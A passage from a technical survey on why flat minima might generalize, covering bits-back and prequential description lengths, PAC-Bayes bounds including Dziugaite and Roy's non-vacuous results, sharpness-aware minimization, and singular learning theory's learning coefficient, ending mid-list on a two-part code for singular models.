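*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this scheme to Wallace in 1990 and credits the name "bits back" to Hinton and van Camp.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting how effective peptide molecules are, with 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. They divided the squared test error by the error from always guessing the mean. Of five runs, the one with the lowest training objective reached 0.286, against 0.967 for the same network without a penalty and 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay.

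However, a worse network had an even shorter total code. All its weights except the output bias were equal and negative, and its relative error was about 1. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights. They had avoided that solution by multiplying the KL term by 0.05 at first and gradually raising the factor to 1.

### The Occam factor as a message length

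For a quadratic loss, one can find the best noise exactly. Let the prior be Gaussian with precision α, as before, and let Q be Gaussian with mean μ and variance s_i² along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. The noise raises the expected data cost from nL(μ) to nL(μ) + ½ Σ n·h_i·s_i². The KL divergence is

α|μ|²/2 + ½ Σ (α·s_i² − 1 − ln(α·s_i²)).

Collecting the terms that contain s_i² gives ½(n·h_i + α)s_i² − ½ ln(α·s_i²) for each direction. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i² to zero yields

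s_i² = 1/(n·h_i + α).

This is the variance of Laplace's approximation to the posterior. Substituting it back, the constants cancel, and the total cost is

nL(μ) + α|μ|²/2 + ½ Σ ln(1 + n·h_i/α).

The best mean μ is the minimum w* of the penalized loss C(w), so the result equals the negative log evidence that Laplace's method gave. With n = 1,000 and α = 1, a direction of curvature 1 needs 5.0 bits and one of curvature 0.001 needs 0.5 bits. A direction with no curvature needs none; its noise is as wide as the prior, so the receiver gets every bit back.

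The agreement extends beyond quadratic losses. Honkela and Valpola show that for any distribution Q, the bits-back length equals −ln Z plus the KL divergence of Q from the true posterior. The message is therefore shortest, with length −ln Z, when the sender uses the posterior itself as Q. The Bayesian and coding arguments for flat minima are thus the same calculation, with the same dependence on the prior, so they are not independent reasons to believe the claim.

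In practice Q is rarely the true posterior. Hinton and van Camp gave every weight independent noise, which is efficient only if the Hessian's eigenvectors line up with the weight axes. If two weights have curvatures of 100 and 0.01 along the diagonals of their plane, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 50.005. With n = 1,000 and α = 1, noise aligned with the eigenvectors takes 10.0 bits, and independent noise takes 15.6. Independent noise cannot be wide along the flat direction alone, because that requires correlated changes in the two weights. Flat minimum search has the same defect because it uses axis-aligned boxes, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber note may underestimate the volume.

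### Codes that never transmit the weights

Blier and Ollivier measured how well deep networks compress labels, counting every bit. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, whose labels take 199,000 bits without a model. For the noisy-weight code, which they call variational, they trained networks to minimize the total length directly, again with independent Gaussian noise.

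One of their experiments supports description length as a measure of what a network has learned. They trained a network by the variational method on MNIST with its true labels and then with random ones. With the true labels, the total description length was less than the number of bits needed to send the labels directly, and about half of it was the KL term, which measures the information in the weights. With random labels, which ordinary training can memorize, the KL term went to zero and the total equaled the number of bits needed to send the labels directly.

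The variational code lengths were nevertheless poor. The best were 89,000 bits for CIFAR-10 and, for MNIST, 22,200 bits in the paper's results table but 24,100 in its text. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small, and on CIFAR-10 they were much less accurate than networks trained in the ordinary way.

Blier and Ollivier compared these lengths with a prequential code, which transmits no weights. The sender encodes the first few labels without a model. Both parties then train the same network on those labels, using the same random seed, and the sender encodes the next block of labels with that network's predictions. They repeat this until all the labels are sent, retraining each time on everything sent so far. The total length is the sum of the losses on each block, measured before the network trains on that block. This resembles the sequential decomposition of the evidence,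 except that ordinary trained networks make the predictions instead of the Bayesian posterior.

This code took 4,100 bits for MNIST and 45,300 bits for CIFAR-10, with networks that reached 99.5% and 93.3% test accuracy. Its length depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Blier and Ollivier compressed CIFAR-10 better with the same deep network when they added randomly altered copies of the images and a normalization step to the training.

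These results weaken the claim that flatness measures complexity. In the variational code, the number of bits needed for the weights depends heavily on how much noise they tolerate, and the total code length was about twice the prequential length on CIFAR-10 and over five times on MNIST. Flatness measured this way gives an upper bound on the bits required, and ranking networks by loose upper bounds may not rank them by complexity.

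The comparison is limited because the two codes reached their best lengths with different networks, and Blier and Ollivier could not say why the variational code did so badly. They suggest that the optimization may have been imperfect, or that Gaussian noise may match the posterior poorly, in which case a better description of the low-loss region would shorten the code. They also consider that the exact Bayesian code might be longer than the prequential one. If so, measuring width better would not close the gap.

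The prequential code is short when the network predicts well on data it has not yet trained on, so its length partly restates the generalization it is meant to explain. Blier and Ollivier interpret the prequential length minus the final network's training loss as the information the weights hold about the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the regret and prove that, on average, it is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights to a receiver who knows how often training on those inputs produces each setting of the weights. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels well and that its weights do not nearly identify those labels, a condition nobody can check directly for a real network.

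Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. An estimate of the information in the weights, based on a Gaussian fit in weight space, had a correlation of only 0.25. Some of the regret's success follows from its definition. The regret divided by n is the average loss on examples not yet used for training minus the final training loss, and the gap is the test loss minus the same training loss.

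### A short code for a sharp minimum

With a fixed prior, a flat minimum has a short code if its weights also lie near the prior's centre. A weight of 10 adds 72 bits to the code under a prior of precision α = 1, however flat the loss is, because α·w²/2 is 50 nats. A short code does not imply a flat minimum, even when the weights lie near the centre, because the sender can choose a code that does not depend on the minimum's width.

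Suppose a weight's best value is exactly 1, with n = 1,000, α = 1 and a curvature of 10,000. The noisy-weight code uses 11.6 bits for the precision and 0.7 for the distance from zero. If the sender and receiver have agreed on a list of eight common values that includes 1, the sender needs only 3 bits, even if the curvature is a million times larger.

Blier and Ollivier describe a real example from experiments by Li and colleagues, who trained a small network on MNIST while letting the weights move only within a random 290-dimensional subspace. The network reached 90% accuracy. The receiver can regenerate the starting weights and the subspace from a shared random seed, so the sender transmits only 290 numbers, or 9,280 bits at 32 bits each, plus the information needed to correct the network's errors. The seed fixes the weights exactly in every other direction, so the loss could be arbitrarily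 steep there without lengthening the description of the network.

*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) likewise gives only an upper limit on the information in the weights, in terms of the trace of the Hessian. Flat minima must therefore contain little information, but the limit doesn't rule out sharp minima that also contain little.

A sharp minimum can also compute the same function as a flat one, as (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) do in the two-weight network described earlier. A receiver who needs only the network's predictions can use either pair of weights, so the sender can transmit (1, 1) in both cases.

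## PAC-Bayes bounds that reward flatness

High evidence or a short code is a reason to expect good generalization, but neither directly bounds the error on new data. PAC-Bayes theorems use the same quantities to prove such a bound. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability over the draw of the training set, the error on new data is not much larger than the training error.

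### The theorem

Assume that the n training examples are independent draws from one source. Choose a prior P over weights without looking at them, and choose a small probability δ. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version of the theorem that they credit to McAllester, Langford and Seeger. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution Q over weights satisfies

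kl(ê(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Q is usually a cloud of random noise around the trained weights. ê(Q) is the fraction of training examples that weights drawn from Q misclassify on average, and e(Q) is the same fraction for new examples. The small kl on the left compares two error rates as if they were biased coins:

kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The KL(Q ‖ P) term on the right is the net length, in nats, of the bits-back code for the weights. The ln(n/δ) term grows as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks, and is about 15 nats for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, we can choose Q after seeing the data, and even search for the Q with the best guarantee.

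Since kl(q ‖ p) is at least 2(q − p)², a weaker but simpler form follows:

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

If Q puts all its probability on one function f from a countable set, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(f)), which gives nearly the bound Wilson sets out. A bound above 1 is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. For two equally common classes, a bound above 50% does not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. Even with no training errors, the theorem guarantees less than 50% error only if the KL divergence is below about 0.69 nats per training example.

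### Why the prior must come before the data

The proof is short for a loss between 0 and 1. Fix a positive number t.

1. For one setting w chosen in advance, the training loss is an average of n independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the average of exp(t · (true loss − training loss)) over possible training sets to exp(t²/8n).
2. Average this quantity over w drawn from P. The limit still holds, because P is the same for every training set and the order of the two averages doesn't matter.
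3. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the prior average for the actual training set is at most exp(t²/8n)/δ.
4. For any quantity X and any Q, the average of X over Q is at most KL(Q ‖ P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(X) over P.

Together, these steps bound the average true loss under Q by the average training loss plus (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ))/t + t/(8n). Choosing t to minimize this bound gives the square-root form, apart from the small logarithmic term.

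Step 2 fails if P depends on the training set. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels until it misclassified only 0.7% of its training examples. After they added noise to its weights, its error was 11.2% on the training set and 50.3% on test data. If someone used this distribution of noisy weights as both P and Q, the KL divergence would be zero, and the formula would wrongly guarantee an error below 12%.

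The prior may still depend on anything chosen without the training data, such as the random starting weights w₀. It may even depend on part of the training data if the bound uses only the remaining examples. One may also try many prior variances by spreading the failure probability over a fixed grid of them, as Dziugaite and Roy do. In their bound, this adds about 12 nats at a prior standard deviation of 0.05.

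Some published flatness bounds are doubtful because their prior depends on the training data. *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization* (Jia and Su, 2020) derives a bound that tightens as the determinant of the curvature matrix falls. Its prior is uniform over a region around the trained minimum where the training loss stays below a threshold. That region depends on the training set, so the PAC-Bayes theorem does not support the bound as stated. The paper's measure may still rank minima well in practice, but that is an empirical claim.

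### Gaussian noise around the trained weights

To see where flatness enters, let Q be Gaussian with mean w and variance σ² for every weight, and let P be Gaussian with the same variance and mean w₀. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and be smooth, because the error rate itself has no useful Hessian. As in the noisy-weight code, the noise raises the training loss in proportion to the curvature, here by about σ²·tr(H)/2. With equal variances, the KL divergence is

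KL(Q ‖ P) = |w − w₀|² / (2σ²).

Wide noise makes the KL divergence small, but it costs training loss at a rate set by the trace of the Hessian. Ignoring the logarithm and writing n for n − 1, the expected loss of the noisy network on new data is at most L(w) plus

σ²·tr(H)/2 + |w − w₀| / (2σ√n).

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ³ = |w − w₀| / (2√n·tr(H)). At this σ the second term is twice the first, and the sum is

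(3/2) · ( tr(H)·|w − w₀|² / (4n) )^(1/3).

The table gives the result for n = 50,000.

| tr(H) | Distance from w₀ | Best σ | Rise in training loss | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.131 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.061 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.607 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.076 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

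The bound becomes vacuous once tr(H)·|w − w₀|² exceeds about 1.19n, even with zero training loss. At a distance of 10 with 50,000 examples, the threshold is a trace of about 590. The total penalty scales with the cube root of the trace, so a tenfold smaller trace cuts it by a factor of only about 2.2. Because the distance is squared, a minimum that is a hundred times flatter but ten times farther from w₀ has the same guarantee.

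The formula simplifies by using the same noise in every direction, although the description-length calculation showed that wider noise in flat directions shortens the description. It also assumes that the loss stays quadratic as far as the noise reaches, which is doubtful for a large σ such as the 0.607 in the third row.

### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

Langford and Caruana computed bounds of this type in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended the method to networks with far more weights than training examples, and they believed theirs were the first non-vacuous bounds in that setting. Their task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images.

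They first trained each network by SGD as usual. Then they centered the prior on the network's random starting weights and gave every weight its own noise variance. They ran 200,000 further optimization steps to minimize the bound, adjusting the means, the noise variances and the prior's variance together. Their guarantees hold with probability 0.965.

| Network | Weights | Test error, trained | Test error, noisy | KL (nats) | Bound on noisy error |
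|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 3 layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 2 layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 1 layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The theorem reproduces the first row. The KL divergence and the logarithmic terms add up to about 0.094 nats per example, and the noisy network's training error is 2.8%. The largest p for which kl(0.028 ‖ p) stays within 0.094 is 0.161, or 16.1%. The simpler square-root form would give a looser bound of about 24.5%.

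The contrast between the first and last rows is the best evidence that the bound captures something about learning. With the same architecture, fitting random labels takes about 39 times the KL divergence of fitting true labels. With true labels, the KL divergence is only 0.011 nats per weight. Even if all of it came from noise narrower than the prior, the noise variance would average only about 20% below the prior's. Most weights therefore tolerate almost as much noise as the prior allows, which is consistent with a large low-loss region around the solution.

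The KL divergence, however, combines the distance from the prior with the narrowness of the noise, and the published totals do not separate the two. Dziugaite and Roy report that centring the prior on w₀ instead of zero gave much better bounds, so distance accounted for a large part of the divergence. They also did not show that SGD favours flat regions. They found one near each SGD solution by searching for it.

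### What makes a bound tight

A bound can be non-vacuous without relying on flatness. The MNIST network in Li and colleagues' experiments takes 9,280 bits to describe, given a shared random seed. Let P be uniform over all strings of that length, and let Q put all its probability on the trained network. The KL divergence is then 6,432 nats, not far from the 5,144 nats in the table above. If the network's training error is 10%, matching its reported 90% accuracy, the theorem limits its true error to about 29% with 60,000 examples, compared with 90% for random guessing. The calculation doesn't use the Hessian, and the guarantee covers the trained network itself.

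Dziugaite and Roy's bounds rely on flatness and distance, whereas this one relies on compression. Both methods use the training set to find a solution with high probability under a prior chosen beforehand. That probability can be high because the solution occupies a wide region or because it has a short description.

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026), gives a much tighter flatness bound. The bound belongs to a related family that limits the average gap between training and test loss using the mutual information between the training set and the final weights. This mutual information is the KL divergence under the best possible prior, averaged over training sets. It can be infinite for SGD, so proofs add noise to the weights, in the analysis only, and account for the resulting change in loss, which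 depends on the curvature.

Earlier bounds of this kind tracked the actual generalization gap poorly. When Peng and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, Wang and Mao's bound rose as the batch size fell, although the actual gap shrank. Peng and colleagues' proof also shifts the weights of each run, and the shift may depend on the run's entire history. One part of their bound has the same form as the formula above, with a cube root of a trace times a squared distance. The trace is of the training Hessian minus the test Hessian. The distance is measured from the average over training runs and counts mainly along sharp directions, so the bound is lowest when the runs differ mostly along flat directions.

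Peng and colleagues report that their bound is only a few percent looser than the true gap. It also tracked the gap correctly as they changed the batch size and learning rate. But nearly all of the bound came from the penalty for shifting the weights, and the part containing the trace and the distance contributed almost nothing.

By definition, this penalty equals the gap at the trained weights minus the gap at the shifted weights. In the setting used for the main plots, the shift moves each network almost exactly to its starting point plus the average change over all runs. That point barely depends on any one training set, so its expected gap is close to zero and the penalty is close to the gap at the trained weights. Peng and colleagues estimated the penalty from held-out images with a quadratic approximation. The close agreement is therefore weak evidence that flatness explains generalization.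 They acknowledge that the bound also could not certify a network from its training data alone.

### From noisy weights to the trained network

Dziugaite and Roy's guarantees apply to networks whose weights receive fresh noise at every prediction. The trained networks without this noise had about half the test error, but the theorem does not imply this. Optimizing the bound also moved the mean weights away from the SGD solution. This shift was small compared with the noise when the labels were true, but large when they were random.

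Earlier researchers found several ways to remove the randomness. Viallard and colleagues proved guarantees for a single draw from Q that hold with high probability over both the draw and the training set. Neyshabur and colleagues used the margin, which is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. If noise changes every output by less than a quarter of a margin γ, the trained network's test error is at most the fraction of test examples on which the noisy network's margin is below γ/2. This method works only for classification, and gradient descent cannot minimize the margin loss directly.

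In June 2026, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculated exactly what it costs to replace the noisy weights with their mean. The extra term is

(rise in training loss due to noise) − (rise in test loss due to noise).

For small Gaussian noise, this extra term is about σ²/2 times the difference between the traces of the training and test Hessians (training minus test). The same difference appears in Peng and colleagues' bound. So a sharp training loss does not weaken the guarantee for the unperturbed network if the test loss is equally sharp at the same weights. If the test loss is sharper, the extra term is negative and the guarantee improves.

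The second trace can't be computed from the training set, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference that holds for all mean weights within a fixed radius R. For noise of standard deviation σ, the main part of the limit is proportional to Rσ/√n times a factor that grows with the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, measured on the training data. The bound therefore depends on flatness again, but through the network's outputs rather than the loss Hessian alone. The theorem requires a smooth loss and includes an unspecified constant. The researchers compare bounds numerically for linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, they test a training penalty inspired by the theory but don't evaluate a guarantee. The step from noisy weights to trained weights is now proved under stated conditions, but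 it has not yet produced a tight numerical guarantee for large networks.

### Upper bounds and rescaled weights

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the error, so a minimum with a poor bound may still generalize well. The bounds in the table rank the networks badly, since the network with a single layer of 600 units has the lowest bound but the highest test error of the three networks trained on true labels.

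Rescaling the weights also changes the bound. In the two-weight network from the beginning of the report, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but with a prior centred on zero, the product of trace and squared distance is 4 at the first point and about 10,002 at the second. This makes the flatness term 13.6 times larger at the second point.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, try to remove this dependence by measuring curvature as tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. A smooth change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so the trace does not change. The proof requires G to be invertible, which fails when moving the weights in some direction leaves every prediction unchanged.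 Jia and Su show that G and H, both computed on the training data, are equal when the predictions match the label probabilities exactly. The trace then equals the number of weights at every such minimum, so it cannot rank them.

Ahmed and colleagues also claim a PAC-Bayes bound in terms of this measure, but their derivation does not establish it. The final formula has the sharpness in a denominator, so the guarantee improves as the minimum becomes sharper, the opposite of their conclusion. An earlier step also uses x as an upper bound on x − 1 − ln x, where x is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. This fails when x is below 1/e, which is the case for a sharp minimum because it tolerates only low-variance noise.

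*Rényi Sharpness*, by Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), avoids the problem in another way, by dividing each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by their sum and measuring how uneven the results are. Rescaling whole layers does not affect this measure in networks with suitable activations. But a layer whose eigenvalues are all 100 has the same score as one whose eigenvalues are all 1, so the measure no longer captures how narrow the basin is. One of the paper's bounds uses a prior that is uniform over a ball containing an ellipsoid around the trained weights. This bound follows from the theorem only if the choice of ball does not depend on the training set.

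A stronger answer to the rescaling objection is to determine how flat a solution that generalizes poorly can become through rescaling. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study this without PAC-Bayes, for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space. They consider solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and define the flatness of each as the smallest Hessian trace achievable by rescaling its hidden units.

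They prove that the flattest solutions cannot include one class of bad solutions, those whose hidden units point almost at right angles to the relevant directions. For ReLU networks, the smallest trace among these bad solutions exceeds the lowest possible trace by a factor of order √n, ignoring logarithms. The second theorem shows that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest has a small test loss. It assumes that the hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are examples, that a network of the same type can reproduce the labels almost exactly, and that the standard deviation of the label noise shrinks faster than 1/n.

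Their experiments used 500 examples, 100-dimensional inputs and 5,000 hidden units. In the simplest problem, with one relevant direction, the flattest solutions generalized for every activation function except ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With several directions, they generalized whenever the labels came from functions close to the network's own activation. The theorems of Vardhan and colleagues cover only the flattest solutions. They do not rank sharper solutions, because rescaling can make a good solution arbitrarily sharp. With other data, such as an XOR problem on inputs of ±1, some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize.

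### What the bound behind sharpness-aware minimization supports

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method by Foret and colleagues, reduces the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights. It is usually justified by a PAC-Bayes bound, which contains the average loss under Gaussian noise. Noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√d. The average loss is therefore at most about the highest loss within a ball of radius ρ = σ√d, and that maximum can replace the average in the bound.

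Take a prior centred on zero with the best possible variance. The KL divergence is then

½ d ln(1 + |w|²/ρ²).

If ρ is smaller than |w|, this is at least 0.35d. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, the square-root term is then at least 1.86, so the bound is vacuous. If ρ is larger than |w|, the ball contains the all-zero weights, where the network can only guess, so the maximum loss is at least that of guessing. No choice of ρ therefore gives a useful bound once d is more than about 5.8 times n. The bound supports SAM's general approach, since reducing the maximum loss at the same ρ and |w| lowers the bound, but it can't explain the performance of large networks trained with SAM.

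The theorem needs only the average, so the bound does not justify using the maximum. Suppose that d is a million, the trace of the Hessian is 100 and the largest eigenvalue is 10. The average rise under the noise is 50σ², while the maximum rise within the ball is 5,000,000σ², or 100,000 times as much. A method that lowered the trace could lower the average rise without reducing the largest eigenvalue.

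To bound the test loss of the trained weights themselves, the argument must also assume that adding noise to them does not lower that loss on average. Peng and colleagues made the same assumption when they computed older information-theoretic bounds for comparison. The assumption is plausible near a good solution, but it cannot be confirmed from the training set. Ahmed and colleagues note that SAM has improved test accuracy for many architectures and data sets. These gains are empirical evidence for the method, but the theorem does not predict their size.

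## Learning coefficient versus Hessian determinant

Most calculations so far have treated the loss around a minimum as quadratic. For a model with two weights, x and y, and loss L = x², the curvature is 2 along x and 0 along y, so det(H) is zero and the quadratic volume formula gives an infinite volume. But if both weights must stay between −1 and 1, the region with loss below ε is a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long, with an area of 4√ε, or 0.004 at ε = 10^−6.

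A natural fix is to drop the zero eigenvalues and let the prior limit the flat directions, as the Occam factor does by giving directions of zero curvature no penalty. This works for the strip, but the loss may still rise along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, because only the second derivative has to be zero. The loss x² + y⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin as x², yet at ε = 10^−6 its low-loss region has an area of 0.00011, about 36 times smaller than that of x². With a prior of precision 1 and 50,000 examples, Laplace's approximation gives no penalty for the weight y, while the exact integral gives a penalty of 3.0 nats.

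Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to handle models like these. It replaces the determinant with the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance falls.

### The volume law

Singular learning theory defines basins by the population loss, which is the average loss on new data from the same source. The training loss is an estimate of it. Let K(w) be the population loss at w minus its value at the minimum w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w* with K(w) < ε. Watanabe proved that, for analytic losses (those that equal their own power series near every point), as ε goes to zero,

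V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity. When m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region after halving an already small tolerance (Furman and Lau, 2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*). In a regular model λ = d/2, which recovers the quadratic law.

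One can work out the areas for four simple losses directly, again with both weights between −1 and 1.

- For x² + y², the region is a disc of radius √ε with area πε, so λ = 1.
- For x², the region is the strip of area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.
- For x² + y⁴, write x = ε^(1/2)·s and y = ε^(1/4)·t. The condition becomes s² + t⁴ < 1, which describes the same shape at every ε, so the area is a constant (3.50) times ε^(3/4). A direction along which the loss rises as the 2k-th power adds 1/(2k) to λ.
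- For x²y², the condition is |xy| < √ε. The region is a cross whose arms run along both axes, and integrating gives an area of 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent is 1/2 and the logarithm makes m = 2.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | λ | m | Area at ε = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0000031 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.00011 |
| x² | 2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0040 |
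| x²y² | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.032 |

The determinant is zero for the last three losses, although their areas differ by a factor of up to almost 300.

For more complicated losses, λ and m can be found by changing variables until the loss is a product of powers, u₁^(2a₁)·u₂^(2a₂)···, up to a positive factor. The change of variables also multiplies the volume element by powers u₁^(b₁)·u₂^(b₂)···. Each coordinate that appears in the loss then gives a number (b + 1)/(2a). The smallest is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together. For x² + y², the substitution x = u, y = uv gives the loss u²(1 + v²) and the volume element |u| du dv, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The loss x²y² is already a product, and both coordinates give 1/2, so m = 2. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable substitutions always exist, but finding them for a real network is hard, and exact values of λ are available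 for only a few model families.

The Hessian's rank r, the number of non-zero eigenvalues, still limits λ. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the volume shrinks like ε^(r/2), as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes. In general λ is at least r/2, because the curved directions alone make the volume shrink that fast. In each of the other d − r directions the loss rises at most about as fast as a fourth power, which adds at most 1/4 to λ. So λ lies between r/2 and (d + r)/4. For a million weights and a rank of 1,000, the range is 500 to 250,250.

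### The free energy formula

Watanabe's main application of λ is to the evidence Z. Its negative logarithm, −ln Z, is the free energy F, a name borrowed from physics. To see how λ enters, ignore for now the random difference between the training loss and the population loss, and measure V(ε) by prior probability instead of uniform volume. Then

Z ≈ exp(−nL(w*)) · ∫ n·exp(−nε) V(ε) dε.

The factor n·exp(−nε) puts nearly all of its weight on tolerances of order 1/n. The evidence thus depends on how much of the prior fits the data to within about 1/n per example. Inserting V(ε) = c·ε^λ gives c·Γ(λ + 1)·n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ ln n plus a constant. Watanabe's theorem includes the logarithmic factor and the randomness of the data:

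F = nL(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + (a term that stays bounded as n grows).

Lau and colleagues apply the same formula to the region around a single minimum, provided no equally good minimum nearby has a smaller λ.

In a regular model the bounded term contains the determinant. With λ = d/2 and the volume of an ellipsoid, its non-random part is

½ ln det(H) − (d/2) ln 2π − ln p(w*),

where p(w*) is the prior density at the minimum. Together with (d/2) ln n, this is Laplace's approximation for large n. Since all regular minima of a network have the same λ, Furman and Lau call the constant c "the meaningful quantity" in the quadratic case.

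When two minima differ in λ, the resulting gap in log evidence grows with n. In an earlier example, halving the curvature in 10,000 directions raised the log evidence by 3,466 nats, regardless of n. Lowering λ by 320 raises it by about the same amount at n = 50,000 and by twice as much at n = 2.5 billion.

The formula also describes a trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.001 higher per example than another, but a λ that is 50 lower. If we compare only the nL and λ ln n terms, the posterior favours the simpler minimum until n reaches about 671,000, and the better-fitting one afterwards. Watanabe calls such a switch a phase transition.

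### What a change of coordinates does

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the minimum. Such a change multiplies the volume of each small piece of weight space by a factor between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so the new volume lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε) at every tolerance. This can change c but not the power of ε or of the logarithm. For this reason, *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) presents λ as a new notion of flatness.

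A change of coordinates changes both the Hessian determinant and the prior density. The two changes cancel, as in Smith and Le's reply about the evidence, so the constant term of the free energy stays the same. Coordinate dependence is therefore an objection to using the determinant alone, but not to using the constant term.

In the two-weight network described earlier, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have λ = 1/2, although the largest Hessian eigenvalue is fifty times larger at the second point. But settings that compute the same function can have different values of λ. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers a small network with output b·a^r·x^r, where a and b are its weights and r is now the power in its activation function. With r = 2 and a true function equal to zero, the loss is proportional to a⁴b². The points a = 1, b =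 0 and a = 0, b = 1 both compute the zero function. At the first, the loss rises quadratically in b, so λ = 1/2. At the second, it rises as a⁴, so λ = 1/4. If the true function is not zero, every solution has λ = 1/2, so the learning coefficient depends on the data as well as the architecture.

### The generalization error λ/n

Because the evidence is a product of sequential predictions, the loss on example n + 1 is the amount by which the free energy grows from n examples to n + 1. On average, this is the population loss at w* plus an excess of λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n ≈ λ/n. The determinant's contribution to the free energy does not depend on n, so it cancels. To leading order, then, λ determines the generalization error of Bayesian prediction, and curvature has no effect. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and the excess is d/(2n).

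The theorem applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not to the output of one trained network. The examples must be independent draws from one source, the weights must lie in a bounded region, and the prior must be positive at the best weights. The log-likelihood must also be analytic in the weights, a condition ReLU networks may not meet because ReLU has a kink at zero.

Watanabe also requires "relatively finite variance", which means that all the best settings of the weights make the same predictions, and that the average log-likelihood ratio between the best setting and any other is at least a fixed multiple of its mean square. Both parts hold if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. They add that most of the theory's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and can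 often be relaxed case by case.

Finally, the formula applies only when n is large enough. For a regular model with a million weights and 50,000 examples, it gives an excess loss of 10 nats per example, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so n is still too small. The theorem does not cover networks trained by gradient descent either. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is a central open question whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

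### A two-part code for singular models

The coding argument for flat minima has a singular version as well. The earlier two-part code, which rounds each weight to a grid, is wasteful in a singular model, because many grid points compute the same function and the message still distinguishes between them. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a code that names distributions instead of weights. It works as follows:

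1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions that the network can produce, such that every other distribution it can produce is within a KL divergence ε of one on the list.
2. They give each listed distribution a probability roughly equal to the fraction of weight space that computes something within ε of it. Naming a distribution then takes ln(total volume / its volume) nats.
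3. The sender finds the best-fitting distribution, transmits the name of the nearest one on the list, and encodes the data with it.

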